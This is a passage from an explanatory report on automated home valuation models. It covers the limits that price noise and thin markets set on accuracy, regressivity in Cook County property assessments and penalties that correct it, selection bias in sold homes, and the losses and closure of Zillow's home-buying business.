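Sagi also compared one property held for a whole period with two properties held one after the other over the same period. The pair involved one extra sale and purchase, and the variance of its combined return was higher by almost exactly the one-time component. The noise therefore seems to come from trading. In Sagi's model, investors value the same building differently and an owner can negotiate with only one bidder at a time, so the price depends on which bidder the owner meets. Professional investors dominate this market and keep detailed accounts, so ignorance or unrecorded repairs are unlikely to explain the result.

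### Giving the model what buyers see

Data on condition can only remove errors caused by unseen condition, such as a leaking roof. The most direct test keeps the sales the same and adds information about each home. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 52,917 Australian sales from 2021 to 2023. The basic model used 29 recorded features, including bedrooms, coordinates and local incomes. A language model then extracted details from each listing, such as whether it mentioned a recent renovation, luxury finishes or a view. An image model converted 264,255 listing photos into numbers and classified each photo as indoor, outdoor, mixed or a floor plan.

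| Information given to boosted trees | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features | 0.294 | 0.217 |
| Plus listing text | 0.158 | 0.110 |
| Plus photos | 0.156 | 0.097 |
| Plus text and photos | 0.125 | 0.079 |

The errors are on a normalized scale, not in percentages, but they can still be compared with each other. Adding text and photos together removed about 82% of the squared error without any additional sales. Most of the apparent noise in the basic model's errors was therefore predictable from information that buyers had.

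Not all of this gain comes from condition. The text features also included distances to shops and stations, and photos and floor plans show a home's size and style as well as its condition. Hossain and colleagues also split the sales at random, so photos of one apartment might have helped the model recognize another in the same building. The basic model was also weak, with the same error as a plain hedonic regression, so a stronger model would have left less for the photos to explain.

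*GenZ* (2025) reports less impressive results for a price model that used a language model's written descriptions of listing photos. The model's median error was about 12%, which is higher than Zillow's for unlisted homes, although the two tests used different sales.

Few studies report the gain separately for different kinds of homes. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that listing text helped most in the medium and high price segments. If that holds generally, descriptions would help less with cheap homes, where fixing a bad roof or old wiring can cost a large share of the home's value. Sellers also write the descriptions and choose the photos, and they have little reason to reveal problems such as damp.

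An inspector has no such motive. In *Learning Real Estate Automated Valuation Models from Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Bergadano, Bertilone and colleagues (2019) trained models on 3,983 professional appraisals from Turin, which graded each home's maintenance, finishes and installations as low, medium or high. But the models predicted the appraiser's valuation, not a sale price, so the study cannot show how much inspections reduce errors in predicting sale prices. Ratings of exterior condition, which researchers have tested in Atlanta and Memphis in work on racial disparities, cost less to collect but don't cover a home's interior.

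### Telling noise from scarcity

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as it trains on more sales. To separate the explanations, a tester would draw one for a single segment, such as rural houses built before 1940, and keep the recorded features the same. In the worked example, the squared error after training on n sales is a + b/n, where a is the noise plus the squared bias. Squared errors of 340 at 25 sales and 272.5 at 100 sales give b = 2,250 and a = 250. The tester could therefore predict, without collecting a thousand sales, that the error would level off at about 15.8%, the square root of 250.

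Real curves are less regular. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes a first stage in which a model has too little data to learn much, a long stage of steady improvement, and a final stage in which irreducible error prevents further improvement. None of the real applications it studied had reached the final stage, and neither had the boosted trees in the three Chinese cities. A market segment with few sales may never provide enough data to show how large its irreducible error is, and a curve can also level off because the model is too simple.

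Repeat sales can show what a floor consists of. If a model misprices a home because of the home's condition, it should make a similar error at the next sale, unless someone has repaired or neglected the home since. If the cause was a hurried seller, the next error should be unrelated. In the example, condition accounts for 144 of the 225 units of noise, so the errors at two sales of the same home would have a correlation of 0.64. A shortage of local sales can also cause lasting errors, but those would tend to affect neighboring homes too.

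Jiang and Zhang measured scatter again with a repeat-sales model, which removes the effect of every lasting quality of a house, whether or not it is in the records. The new estimates were closely correlated with the old ones. Unusual and older houses are therefore hard to price even relative to their own past prices, and adding permanent features to the records would not fully solve the problem.

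To hold sales density equal, one could compare a subdivision of nearly identical houses with a neighborhood of mixed Victorian ones where the same number of homes sell each year. Larger errors in the mixed neighborhood would be evidence against attributing them simply to a shortage of sales. The five-place comparison by Popelier and colleagues provides similar evidence, since São Paulo had closer comparables than King County but larger errors. *Idiosyncratic Risk of House Prices* used about 26 million sales in 7,580 US zip codes, or some 3,400 per zip code, and still found higher house-specific risk in the poorest and richest zip codes than in those between. Such differences also make it hard to state one error range for all homes, as uneven results in Oslo illustrate.

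Supporters of the shortage explanation can reply that areas with the same density of sales may differ in how much evidence they provide about a given house. Twenty sales in the subdivision are all good comparables, but twenty in the Victorian neighborhood may include only two houses like the one being valued. On this view, a varied market is thin because each kind of house has few sales. Jiang and Zhang's own method relies on this link, since they treat a house that differs from its neighbors as one with a thin market.

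A thin market can also create noise directly. If buyers' valuations of a house vary by 15% and the highest bidder pays their full bid, the price varies by about 12.4% between hypothetical sales with two bidders, but by only 7.9% with twenty. Cheung, Galimberti and Vermeulen (2024), in *Evidence on the determinants and variation of idiosyncratic risk in housing markets*, studied about a million repeat sales in New Zealand and linked higher risk to thin markets, unusual houses and poor access to information. Risk was 25% higher on the sparsely populated West Coast than in Auckland. Those conditions often occur in the same places, so it is hard to tell from a regional comparison which matters most.

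Noise makes a shortage of sales more harmful, because each sale is weaker evidence. Jiang and Zhang calculate that if sale prices scatter by 26%, an average of three to seven perfectly matched comparables would be off by 10 to 15%. With a scatter of 9%, seven comparables would bring that error down to 3.4%. Reaching the same accuracy in the noisier market would take about 58 comparables.

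## The case that the training objective pulls values toward the average

Suppose the two 1975 houses with identical records sell for $160,000 (the one with a leaking roof) and $240,000 (the one with a new kitchen). A model must give both the same value, v, and the squared error, (v − 160,000)² + (v − 240,000)², is smallest when v is $200,000. A model that minimizes this error therefore overvalues the cheaper house by 25% and undervalues the more expensive one by 17%.

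More sales of such houses would leave the estimate at $200,000, because that is the correct average for houses with those records. Across a county, the same pull toward the average makes valuation ratios fall as prices rise, a pattern called regressivity.

### The slope of the error

Many AVMs predict the logarithm of price, which puts errors on a percentage scale. Let Y be a home's log price and X its recorded features. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is f(X) = E[Y|X], the average log price of homes with those features. Its error, e = f(X) − Y, is the logarithm of the valuation ratio, so a positive error is an overvaluation. The covariance of the error with log price is:

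Cov(e, Y) = Cov(f(X), Y) − Var(Y) = Var(f(X)) − Var(Y)

The second step holds because the part of Y that the features leave unexplained has no correlation with f(X). R² is the explained share of the variance, Var(f(X))/Var(Y). Dividing the covariance by Var(Y) gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the errors against log price:

slope = −(1 − R²)

Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove the same covariance result in *Fair Property Tax*. The slope is negative even for the best possible predictor, unless the features explain every difference in price.

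With an R² of 0.9, the slope of log error against log price is −0.1. A home that sells for half the geometric-mean price lies 0.69 below the average log price, so its expected log error is 0.069, an overvaluation of about 7%. At a quarter of the mean price the overvaluation is about 15%, and at four times the mean the model undervalues the home by about 13%. If R² is 0.8, the two overvaluations rise to about 15% and 32%.

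The tilt disappears if homes are grouped by estimate instead of price, because e has zero covariance with f(X). On the log scale, homes that the best predictor values at $200,000 sell for that much on average. A lender who groups loans by model value would therefore not see the tilt that an assessor would find by grouping the same homes by sale price.

### How assessors measure the pattern

Assessors distinguish horizontal equity (equal treatment of similar homes) from vertical equity (equal treatment of cheap and expensive homes). The table defines their usual measures and applies them to the five invented homes, A to E, whose valuation ratios range from 0.92 to 1.30.

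| Measure | Definition | Homes A to E | Preferred range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of dispersion (COD) | Average distance of the ratios from the median ratio, as a percentage of the median | 8.7 | 5 to 15 |
| Price-related differential (PRD) | Mean ratio divided by the price-weighted mean ratio (total value over total price) | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Price-related bias (PRB) | Change in the ratio for each doubling of home value, as a fraction of the median ratio | −0.16 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
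| Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI) | Median ratio of the highest-value group minus that of the lowest, as a percentage of the overall median | too few sales | −10% to 10% |

The COD measures horizontal equity, and the PRD, PRB and VEI measure vertical equity. A PRD above 1, or a negative PRB or VEI, suggests regressivity. The PRD is the simplest of the three vertical measures to calculate, but the Lincoln Institute's *Equity in Property Tax Assessments* (2024) warns that a few high-priced homes can make it falsely suggest regressivity.

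The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) publishes voluntary standards for these measures. The May draft of its *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) would make the VEI the primary test of vertical equity. Members objected that the previous draft gave too little space to other measures, according to IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies Summary of Changes* (2026), so the May draft also describes the PRB and PRD. The 2013 standard applies until the board approves a new one.

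The VEI compares halves of the sample if there are 20 to 50 sales, quarters if there are 51 to 500, and tenths if there are more. A result fails only if it is outside ±10% and the nearest ends of the two groups' 90% confidence intervals are more than 10% of the overall median apart.

In the draft's worked example of 54 sales, the median ratio is 0.728 for the cheapest quarter, 1.149 for the most expensive quarter and 0.868 overall, which gives a VEI of 48.5%. The sample fails because the confidence intervals are 17.6% apart, and the valuations favor owners of cheap homes. If the intervals were wide enough, the same VEI would pass.

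### When the sale price creates the pattern

A model that correctly values three homes at exactly $200,000 each can still look regressive. If bargaining and luck lead the homes to sell for $180,000, $200,000 and $220,000, their valuation ratios are 1.11, 1.00 and 0.91. The sale price determines a home's rank and is also the denominator of its ratio, so a price that is high by chance raises the rank and lowers the ratio, and a price that is low by chance does the reverse.

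Ranking by the model's value has the opposite effect, because a value that is too high raises both the rank and the ratio. The IAAO draft therefore ranks homes by the average of the sale price and the model's value, after dividing the value by the median ratio. The PRB uses the same average.

Averaging the price and the estimate reduces the bias but does not always remove it. The effects of price noise and model error cancel if the two are independent and equally large. They do not cancel for the best predictor, because its error is negatively correlated with price and uncorrelated with the estimate. On the log scale, the error's covariance with the average is therefore half its covariance with price alone. By that calculation, the best predictor would have a PRB of roughly −0.04 with an R² of 0.9, and roughly −0.06 with an R² of 0.85. The second figure is outside the preferred range, even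 though no model with the same features could predict log prices better.

How unfair this is depends on what the features leave out. In the earlier example, unseen condition contributed 144 of the 225 units of noise variance, and bargaining contributed the other 81. A leaking roof lowers what a home is worth, so the owner is overassessed if the model doesn't account for it. A hurried sale lowers the price but not the home's worth, so an assessment above that price is not necessarily too high.

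If R² is 0.9, the total variance of log prices in that example is 2,250 units. The slope against market value, instead of sale price, is −144/(2,250 − 81), or −0.066, so the overvaluation at half the mean is 4.7% instead of 7%. Noise in sale prices accounts for about a third of the apparent tilt.

### The Cook County test

The most detailed test comes from Acevedo Villena and colleagues, two of whom work at the Cook County Assessor's Office. They rebuilt the main parts of the office's valuation process for houses and small apartment buildings, excluding condominiums, using 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024. They trained models on the oldest 90% of these sales and tested them on the newest 10%. They then retrained the models on the full set and tested them on 26,641 sales from 2025.

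The table compares a linear regression with LightGBM, the boosted-tree software that the office uses, on the newest 10% of the 2016–2024 sales. It also includes three corrections, which the following paragraphs explain. R² is for prices in dollars, and the log error is the root mean squared error in log price.

| Model | R² | Log error | COD | PRD | PRB | VEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.799 | 0.322 | 24.7 | 1.042 | −0.016 | −11.6% |
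| LightGBM | 0.894 | 0.289 | 21.6 | 1.069 | −0.091 | −26.5% |
| With Direct penalty | 0.901 | 0.290 | 21.6 | 1.054 | −0.066 | −18.6% |
| With Surrogate penalty | 0.897 | 0.298 | 21.4 | 1.049 | −0.045 | −12.6% |
| With rescaled estimates | 0.900 | 0.290 | 21.5 | 1.055 | −0.066 | −19.1% |

LightGBM predicted prices much better than the linear regression but was more regressive, and the same was true for 2025 sales. Most of its regressivity was at the bottom of the market. The cheapest tenth of homes, ranked by the averaged measure of value, had a median ratio of 1.15 (1.19 in 2025). The medians for the other nine tenths were all between 0.91 and 0.96.

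The linear model was less accurate than LightGBM, but its slope was closer to zero (−0.092 versus −0.150). For two least-squares models tested on the same sales, the slope formula makes the slope proportional to the squared error, which would have given the linear model a slope of about −0.19. The likely reason for the difference is that the linear estimates were too spread out, with high ones tending to be too high and low ones too low. This brings the slope closer to zero without making individual estimates more accurate. The two models also processed the features differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of boosted trees.

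### Penalizing the tilt

Acevedo Villena and colleagues then changed the training objective and kept the sales, features and type of model the same. Their Direct penalty targets the covariance between error and log price. Where yᵢ is the log price of sale i, eᵢ its log error and ȳ the average log price, they calculate:

C = (1/n) Σ eᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)

and add (ρ/2)C² to the usual average squared error. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When C is negative, the penalty pushes estimates down for sales below the average log price and up for sales above it.

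The Surrogate penalty instead weights each squared error by 1 + ρ(yᵢ − ȳ)², so sales far from the average count for more. At the setting in the table, ρ = 0.954, a sale at the geometric-mean price has a weight of 1, a sale at half that price 1.46, and a sale at a quarter of it 2.83.

Suppose the geometric mean price is $320,000 and two homes with identical records sell for $80,000 and $120,000. Minimizing ordinary squared error in log price gives both homes a value of about $98,000. The Surrogate weights lower it to about $94,000 because the cheaper sale counts for more.

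The Surrogate reduced the size of the PRB by 49% (90% interval 46.8–50.8%) on the newest 2016–2024 sales and by 39% (37.7–41.4%) on the 2025 sales, compared with the same software run without a penalty. Log error rose by 3.1% and 1.7%, respectively. The Direct setting in the table reduced the size of the PRB by 26% and 24%, with almost no change in log error.

Both penalties raised R² slightly, mainly by changing the overall level of values. After the researchers adjusted for that level, the gains shrank or reversed.

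The correction was also incomplete. With the Surrogate penalty, the cheapest thirtieth of homes by sale price still had a median ratio of 1.53. A penalty about ten times as strong brought the PRB to 0.013 and the VEI to 0.2%, but some low- and middle-priced homes then had ratios well below 1. The average dollar error rose from about $76,000 to $78,000. Such measures can therefore be close to their ideal values even when a model overvalues homes at one price level and undervalues them at another.

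Rescaling the estimates provides much of the benefit without retraining. The rescaled model in the table multiplies the ordinary log estimates' distance from the average by 1.027, which gives almost the same results as the Direct penalty. Multiplying by 1.160 removed the slope in cross-validation, but R² on the newest 2016–2024 sales fell to 0.806 and the average error rose to about $87,000.

The assessor's public software now offers the Direct penalty as an option. These results come from a research version of the process, so they do not show what the penalty would do to official assessments.

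### Other counties

Acevedo Villena and colleagues repeated the test with ATTOM's commercial data for eight other counties, including Philadelphia, Maricopa in Arizona and King in Washington. They set each penalty to reduce the log slope by about 25% in cross-validation on earlier sales, then tested the models on 2025 sales. Before any correction, the PRB was negative in every county, from −0.048 in Miami-Dade to −0.203 in Philadelphia.

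| Correction | Median PRB reduction | Range | Median rise in log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 62% | 41–73% | 1.2% |
| Surrogate | 64% | 49–92% | 2.9% |
| Rescaling | 53% | 39–74% | 0.8% |

The log error rose in every county, by as much as 11.1% for the Surrogate in Middlesex, Massachusetts. The first round of 2025 results included a few implausible records, such as a $118.5 million building listed as a single-family house, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them. Removing 253 of Maricopa's 2025 records, along with similar ones from the training data, raised its R² from 0.297 to 0.858. A few bad records can therefore distort R² far more than any of these penalties do.

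The uncorrected slopes were generally steeper in counties with larger log errors, as the formula predicts. Philadelphia had a slope of −0.308 and a log error of 0.312, while Maricopa had −0.140 and 0.198. St. Louis County was an exception, with the flattest slope (−0.125) despite a log error of 0.300. This is consistent with the formula if prices there vary more widely, because the same error is then a smaller share of the total variation.

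### Separate models for cheap and expensive homes

Another remedy is to use separate models for homes in different price ranges, so that no model averages over the whole market. Candogan, Han and Lu (2023), in *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, started from Cook County's 2022 model and divided homes into K groups by their previous year's assessment, with a model for each group. With five groups, one model covers the fifth of homes with the lowest assessments, another covers the next fifth, and so on. Each model still pulls values toward an average, but only the average of similarly priced homes.

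A simple split can give very different values to two nearly identical homes on either side of a cutoff. Candogan and colleagues therefore blend the groups, so that some homes near a cutoff help train the neighboring model. The chance that a home is transferred falls quickly for more distant groups.

They report that the method improved both fairness and R² compared with the county's model, and they argue that regressivity is an artifact of the algorithm. The gain in R² suggests that the original model missed some predictable differences. But the previous assessment, which determines a home's group, may contain information that the other features lack.

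Their fairness measures also rank homes by sale price. One takes pairs of homes from different price groups and adds up how far the cheaper home's ratio exceeds the more expensive one's. The other penalizes overvaluation most for cheap homes and undervaluation most for expensive ones. Even the best predictor would score badly on both if prices were noisy, so a poor score is weak evidence that the algorithm is faulty.

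### Model failure or missing information

Unexplained variation could produce a tilt as steep as the one in Cook County. The sale weights reported by Acevedo Villena and colleagues imply that half of the training sales were priced within a factor of about 1.5 of the geometric mean. If log prices followed a bell curve, a log error of 0.289 would leave about 21% of their variation unexplained, and the formula would give a slope of about −0.21. The real distribution has heavier tails, so the unexplained share is somewhat smaller, but LightGBM's slope of −0.150 is probably no steeper than that of the best predictor with the same R².

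Squared error is nearly flat around its minimum, so a mild correction would add little error even to the best predictor. A small increase in error after such a correction therefore does not prove that the original model had failed. On 2025 sales, however, the Direct setting in the table reduced both the tilt and the log error, the latter by 0.4%, so the original estimates were probably a little closer to the average than the training objective required.

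The high ratios among the cheapest tenth of homes need a further explanation. If unexplained variation were equally large at every price, ratios would fall steadily as prices rose. Instead, they dropped sharply after the first tenth and then stayed almost level. Ratios also varied most among the lowest-priced sales. This could happen if the cheapest sales include many houses that look ordinary in the records but had severe damage or unusual sale terms. Having too few cheap sales could have a similar effect, since a tree with little data must average over a wider range of homes.

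Adding features to a model can test these possibilities. If missing information causes most of the tilt, the model should become both more accurate and less regressive. Smith, Harvey and Berry found that extra property features improved the accuracy of simulated assessment models in most cases, and when accuracy improved, fairness almost always did too. Publicly available Census data significantly improved both.

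Most of the overall tilt therefore seems to come from missing information and noisy prices, and a smaller part from the model itself. A penalty can remove part of the tilt without new information, but it cannot identify which houses have leaking roofs. If an estimate of half the mean price was right on average, multiplying its log distance from the mean by 1.160 lowers it by about 10%. The reduction benefits owners of damaged homes, but it also benefits owners of sound homes with the same records, which may already have been undervalued.

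### Who pays the tax

In a county that taxes homes at 2% of assessed value, a $100,000 home with a valuation ratio of 1.15 has a tax bill of $2,300, or 2.3% of its price. A $400,000 home with a ratio of 0.93 has a bill of $7,440, or 1.86%. If Cook County used LightGBM's values as assessments without adjusting them, tax as a share of sale price would typically be 20 to 26% higher for the cheapest tenth of homes than for the other nine tenths.

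The gap was once much larger. Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023) reports a finding by Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago that in 2018 the county's least expensive homes had an effective tax rate nearly twice that of the most expensive. In 2021, the assessor replaced separate township models with a single county-wide one and adopted richer data. Berry's preliminary results after the 2022 assessments showed much less regressivity. A 2026 working paper by Meng Liu, which Acevedo Villena and colleagues cite, also finds that assessments became less regressive after the 2021 reform.

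This is consistent with the finding that LightGBM was more regressive than a linear regression. That test used a new county-wide linear model rather than a copy of the old township models, and official assessments also reflect later adjustments. The new model and the richer data arrived together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone.

Replacing officials' judgment with a model can also make taxes fairer. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports an experiment in Dakar, Senegal, that varied how much property valuations relied on officials or on an algorithm. The algorithm improved accuracy, horizontal equity and vertical equity, as measured against benchmark values from real estate assessors. Because the benchmarks were not sale prices, luck in bargaining could not have created the result.

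Some unequal tax burdens do not result from a home's price or neighborhood. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) compared homeowners within US Census block groups, which have about 1,200 residents each. Relative to market price, minority owners' assessments were 5–6% higher than those of their nonminority neighbors, and the gap appeared across the income distribution. Most assessors probably don't know an owner's race, but records from Cook County suggest that appeals are one cause, since their use or success differed by race. Changing a model's training objective would not remove that difference.

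## The case that sold homes misrepresent the homes being valued

An AVM is trained on past sales, which can bias its estimates when lenders and assessors apply it to homes that have not sold, or when investors apply it to homes they will resell in a later market.

### Which homes sell

Suppose a county has 1,000 houses with identical records, but 700 are in good repair and worth $220,000 each, while 300 are run-down and worth $160,000 each. The average value is $202,000. Owners of run-down houses tend to put off selling, so in a typical year 5% of the good houses sell but only 2% of the run-down ones. The 41 sales (35 good houses and six run-down ones) have an average price of about $211,200. A model trained on these sales would value all 1,000 houses at that average, which is 4.6% above the true average and 32% above the value of a run-down house. Next year's sales would have the same mix,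 so testing the model on them would show no bias.

Let Y be the price a home would fetch, X its recorded features, and S an indicator that equals 1 if the home sells. The bias is:

E[Y | X, S = 1] − E[Y | X] = Cov(Y, S | X) / P(S = 1 | X)

The bias is zero if, among homes with the same records, the chance of a sale is unrelated to the price. If small apartments sell three times as often as mansions, the harm is small because the records include size. The model has fewer mansions to learn from, but analysts can give each mansion sale more weight. They cannot do the same for run-down houses, because they cannot tell which of the sold homes are run-down.

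The bias can also go the other way. Foreclosures and sales after an owner's death bring neglected houses to the market, so where such sales are common, sold homes may be in worse condition than unsold ones.

Many homes listed for sale never produce a price. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) reports that slightly less than half of the US listings it examined led to a sale within three months, and only 70% within a year. If the other 30% would have fetched 10% less than the homes that sold, the average for all listed homes would be 3% below the average sale price.

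The size of this bias is hard to measure because unsold homes have no sale prices to compare with the model's values. Sales prompted by a job move may be the closest thing to a random sample of homes, since the owner's reason for selling has little to do with the condition of the house. A tester could check whether a model's errors on those sales differ from its errors on other sales.

About a dozen US states, including Alaska, Texas and Utah, do not require disclosure of sale prices. This probably explains why Zillow publishes values but no error figures for Alaska. Modelers in these states depend largely on listing services, which miss many private sales. Private sales can also differ from listed ones in price. Buchak and colleagues found that companies making instant cash offers, which often buy homes their owners never listed, paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for comparable homes.

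### Prices from an earlier market

Even a perfect sample of homes would have prices from the past. Buyers and sellers usually agree on a price weeks before the sale closes, and the sale record takes even longer to reach a model. If prices rise by 1.5% a month and the newest training prices are three months old, a model that ignores the trend values every home about 4.4% too low.

A model that extrapolates the trend avoids this error until the trend changes. Suppose a company forecasts resale prices six months ahead by assuming that prices will keep growing 1.5% a month, but growth slows to 0.3%. The company forecasts a 9.3% rise, but prices rise only 1.8%, so every forecast is 7.4% too high.

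Random splits hide this problem because the training and test sales come from the same months. Suppose the model's other errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7%. A random split would give a P10 of about 85%, but on sales six months later, with every forecast 7.4% too high, P10 would be about 64%. The Australian test by Hossain and colleagues used a random split across a boom and a sharp rise in interest rates, so its errors do not show how accurately the models would have valued homes when the market turned. The Cook County test on newer sales is closer to how assessors use a model.

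According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, an upgrade to its model that year, during the pandemic boom, let the algorithm react more quickly to market trends. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) compares the three months before the June 2021 upgrade with the three months after it. The average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, and the 95th percentile of errors fell from 23.41% to 16.37%. Slow reaction to rising prices probably caused some of the earlier error, but the comparison does not show how much, because the upgrade also introduced neural networks and longer property histories.

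Zillow's median error for off-market homes was 7.26% in that annual report, about the same as in 2025 and 2026. The 2022 rise in mortgage rates therefore caused no lasting increase in the national error, perhaps because Zillow keeps updating the model with new sales. But these figures measure the error in estimates of current value. They are a poor guide to the accuracy of a six-month price forecast, which a company needs if it buys homes to resell.

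### Why accepted offers are too high

Such a company also faces a selection problem that would exist even if prices never changed. Suppose it offers each owner the model's value, which differs from the home's true value by a percentage error e. Across all homes, e follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value, so the company buys only where e is positive. Its average overpayment is:

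E[e | e > 0] = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

Even though the model is unbiased over all homes, accepted offers are about 5.6% too high on average if σ is 7%, and 12% too high if σ is 15%, as it might be in a thin market. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because its result does not depend on which owners would have accepted an offer.

Owners rarely know their home's value exactly. If their estimates are also off by 7%, and those errors are independent of the model's, the overpayment falls to 3.9%. The company can offer less than the model's value, and some owners will take less in return for a quick sale. The table shows how these two amounts affect the result when σ is 7% and owners know their home's value.

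| Discount owners would accept | Discount in the offer | Share of owners who accept | Average price paid, relative to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | +5.6% |
| 0% | 5% | 24% | +4.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | +0.6% |
| 10% | 5% | 76% | −2.2% |

Lower offers alone don't solve the problem. If owners will not sell below value, every purchase is an overpayment, and a larger discount mainly reduces the number of purchases. The company can profit only if enough owners will give up more money for a quick sale than the company loses through valuation errors.

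### The closure of Zillow Offers

Instant buyers, or iBuyers, are companies that use an AVM to make cash offers on homes within hours and then resell them. Zillow entered this business in 2018 with trials in Phoenix and Las Vegas, according to *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022). Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors to expect up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years.

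On an earnings call in November 2021, Barton said Zillow had wanted to earn money from quick trades, not from bets on the market (Zillow, 2021). This required forecasting prices three to six months ahead, accurately enough to keep the return on each home within two percentage points of break-even. The table gives the 2021 revenue and direct costs of Zillow's home-buying segment, from the company's annual report.

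| Quarter of 2021 | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $704m | $645m | 8.5% |
| Second | $777m | $708m | 9.0% |
| Third | $1,186m | $1,423m | −20.0% |
| Fourth | $3,348m | $3,332m | 0.5% |

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its inventory by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). Without the write-down, the gross margin would have been about 5.7%. The homes Zillow had sold therefore brought in more than their direct costs, and the loss came from lower forecasts for the homes it still held.

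On October 18, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing limits on its capacity to renovate and process homes. On November 2, its board decided to close the business and cut about a quarter of the company's workforce. Zillow then held about 9,800 homes and had about 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia (2021), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Barton mainly blamed unpredictable prices. Inman (2021) quoted him as saying, "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible."

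The write-downs were themselves based on forecasts. Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. But its write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, only about $104 million more than the third-quarter write-downs alone. Zillow confirmed that its fourth-quarter inventory losses were lower than expected.

### Competing explanations for the losses

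Four explanations are plausible: Zillow misjudged where the market was going, owners mainly accepted offers that were too high, managers chose to bid too much, or the company bought homes faster than it could renovate and sell them.

Zillow's results support forecasting error over selective acceptance as the explanation. Its return per home went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7% in the fourth, and Barton said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. Selective acceptance makes a buyer overpay, so it cannot explain gains far above target. A forecast that missed the acceleration in prices and then the slowdown would explain both the gains and the losses.

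Economists call the second problem adverse selection, and Buchak and colleagues provide the best evidence on it. They studied instant buyers from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, Georgia. They identified hard-to-price homes by fitting a hedonic model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before instant buyers existed, and recording which features went with large errors. Instant buyers avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. Adverse selection would lower the average return on such homes, whereas random pricing errors would only make returns more variable.

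Still, adverse selection seems to have been manageable in those years. Instant buyers earned a gross spread of about 5% between purchase and sale. They resold homes for 1.6% more than other sellers got for comparable ones, although they did little renovation. If they had been buying many homes with hidden defects, they would probably have resold them at a discount.

Buchak and colleagues argue that conditions in 2021 were much worse for instant buyers. An owner who can sell through an ordinary listing within weeks has little reason to accept a discount for speed, so the owners who still sell to an instant buyer are mostly those whose homes it has overvalued. In June 2021, the median time for a listed home to find a buyer was under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. In the researchers' simulation of a market where homes typically sell in about 30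 days, roughly 80% of the homes that the instant buyer judged sound were of low quality, and its market share fell almost to zero.

That simulation relies on a model calibrated to calmer years, and the researchers had no data on Zillow's purchases in 2021. Zillow bought homes from about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. Such a low rate could result from adverse selection, but it could also result from Zillow making low offers to everyone.

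Some evidence suggests that Zillow also chose to bid aggressively. It reportedly adjusted its algorithms in 2021 to make higher offers, and won more homes than it could handle. Lambert describes a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, asked $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, a 6% loss before costs. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reported that Bank of America analysts examined more than 300 homes Zillow was trying to resell and concluded that it had vastly overpaid in some cities.

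Zillow's competitors faced the same market but appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021, according to Buchak and colleagues. Zillow's decision to keep expanding therefore contributed to the size of its losses. The competitors' caution does not show that their valuations were more accurate, since a company can limit its losses from a poor model by buying fewer homes.

Limited capacity probably made the losses larger but did not start them. Zillow spent $62.3 million in 2021 on holding homes while they were for sale, far less than the $407.9 million in write-downs. Delays did more harm by requiring Zillow to forecast prices further ahead. A home that takes six months to resell instead of three goes through twice as many months of price changes.

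Forecast error is the best-supported explanation for the swing from gains to losses, and rapid expansion multiplied the losses. How much adverse selection added is unclear. Zillow could use its records to find out by comparing its offers with later sale prices, since many of the owners who rejected its offers must have sold to someone else. Accepted and rejected offers would both exceed later sale prices by similar amounts if the forecasts were too high for the whole market, whereas only the accepted offers would be too high if adverse selection was the problem.

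### When estimates influence prices

Published estimates can also change the sale prices later used to train the model, because sellers may consult them before setting an asking price and buyers before bidding.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation*, measured each step of the feedback loop in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Better homes have both higher estimates and higher prices, so to isolate the effect of the estimates they used Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019, which abruptly changed many estimates although the homes had not changed. An estimate that was 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. Zillow's estimates then changed immediately in response to new asking and sale prices, completing the loop.

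Malik and Manzoor also used algorithm updates and found that raising an estimate by $10,000 raised the expected sale price by about $1,500, a reliance of 15%. When a home sold for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes rose by at least $2,000 each. At $2,000 per $10,000, a $10,000 overestimate of one home would add $1,500 to its price, $300 to each similar home's estimate and $45 to the price of any of those homes that sold, so the effect on any one home soon becomes negligible.

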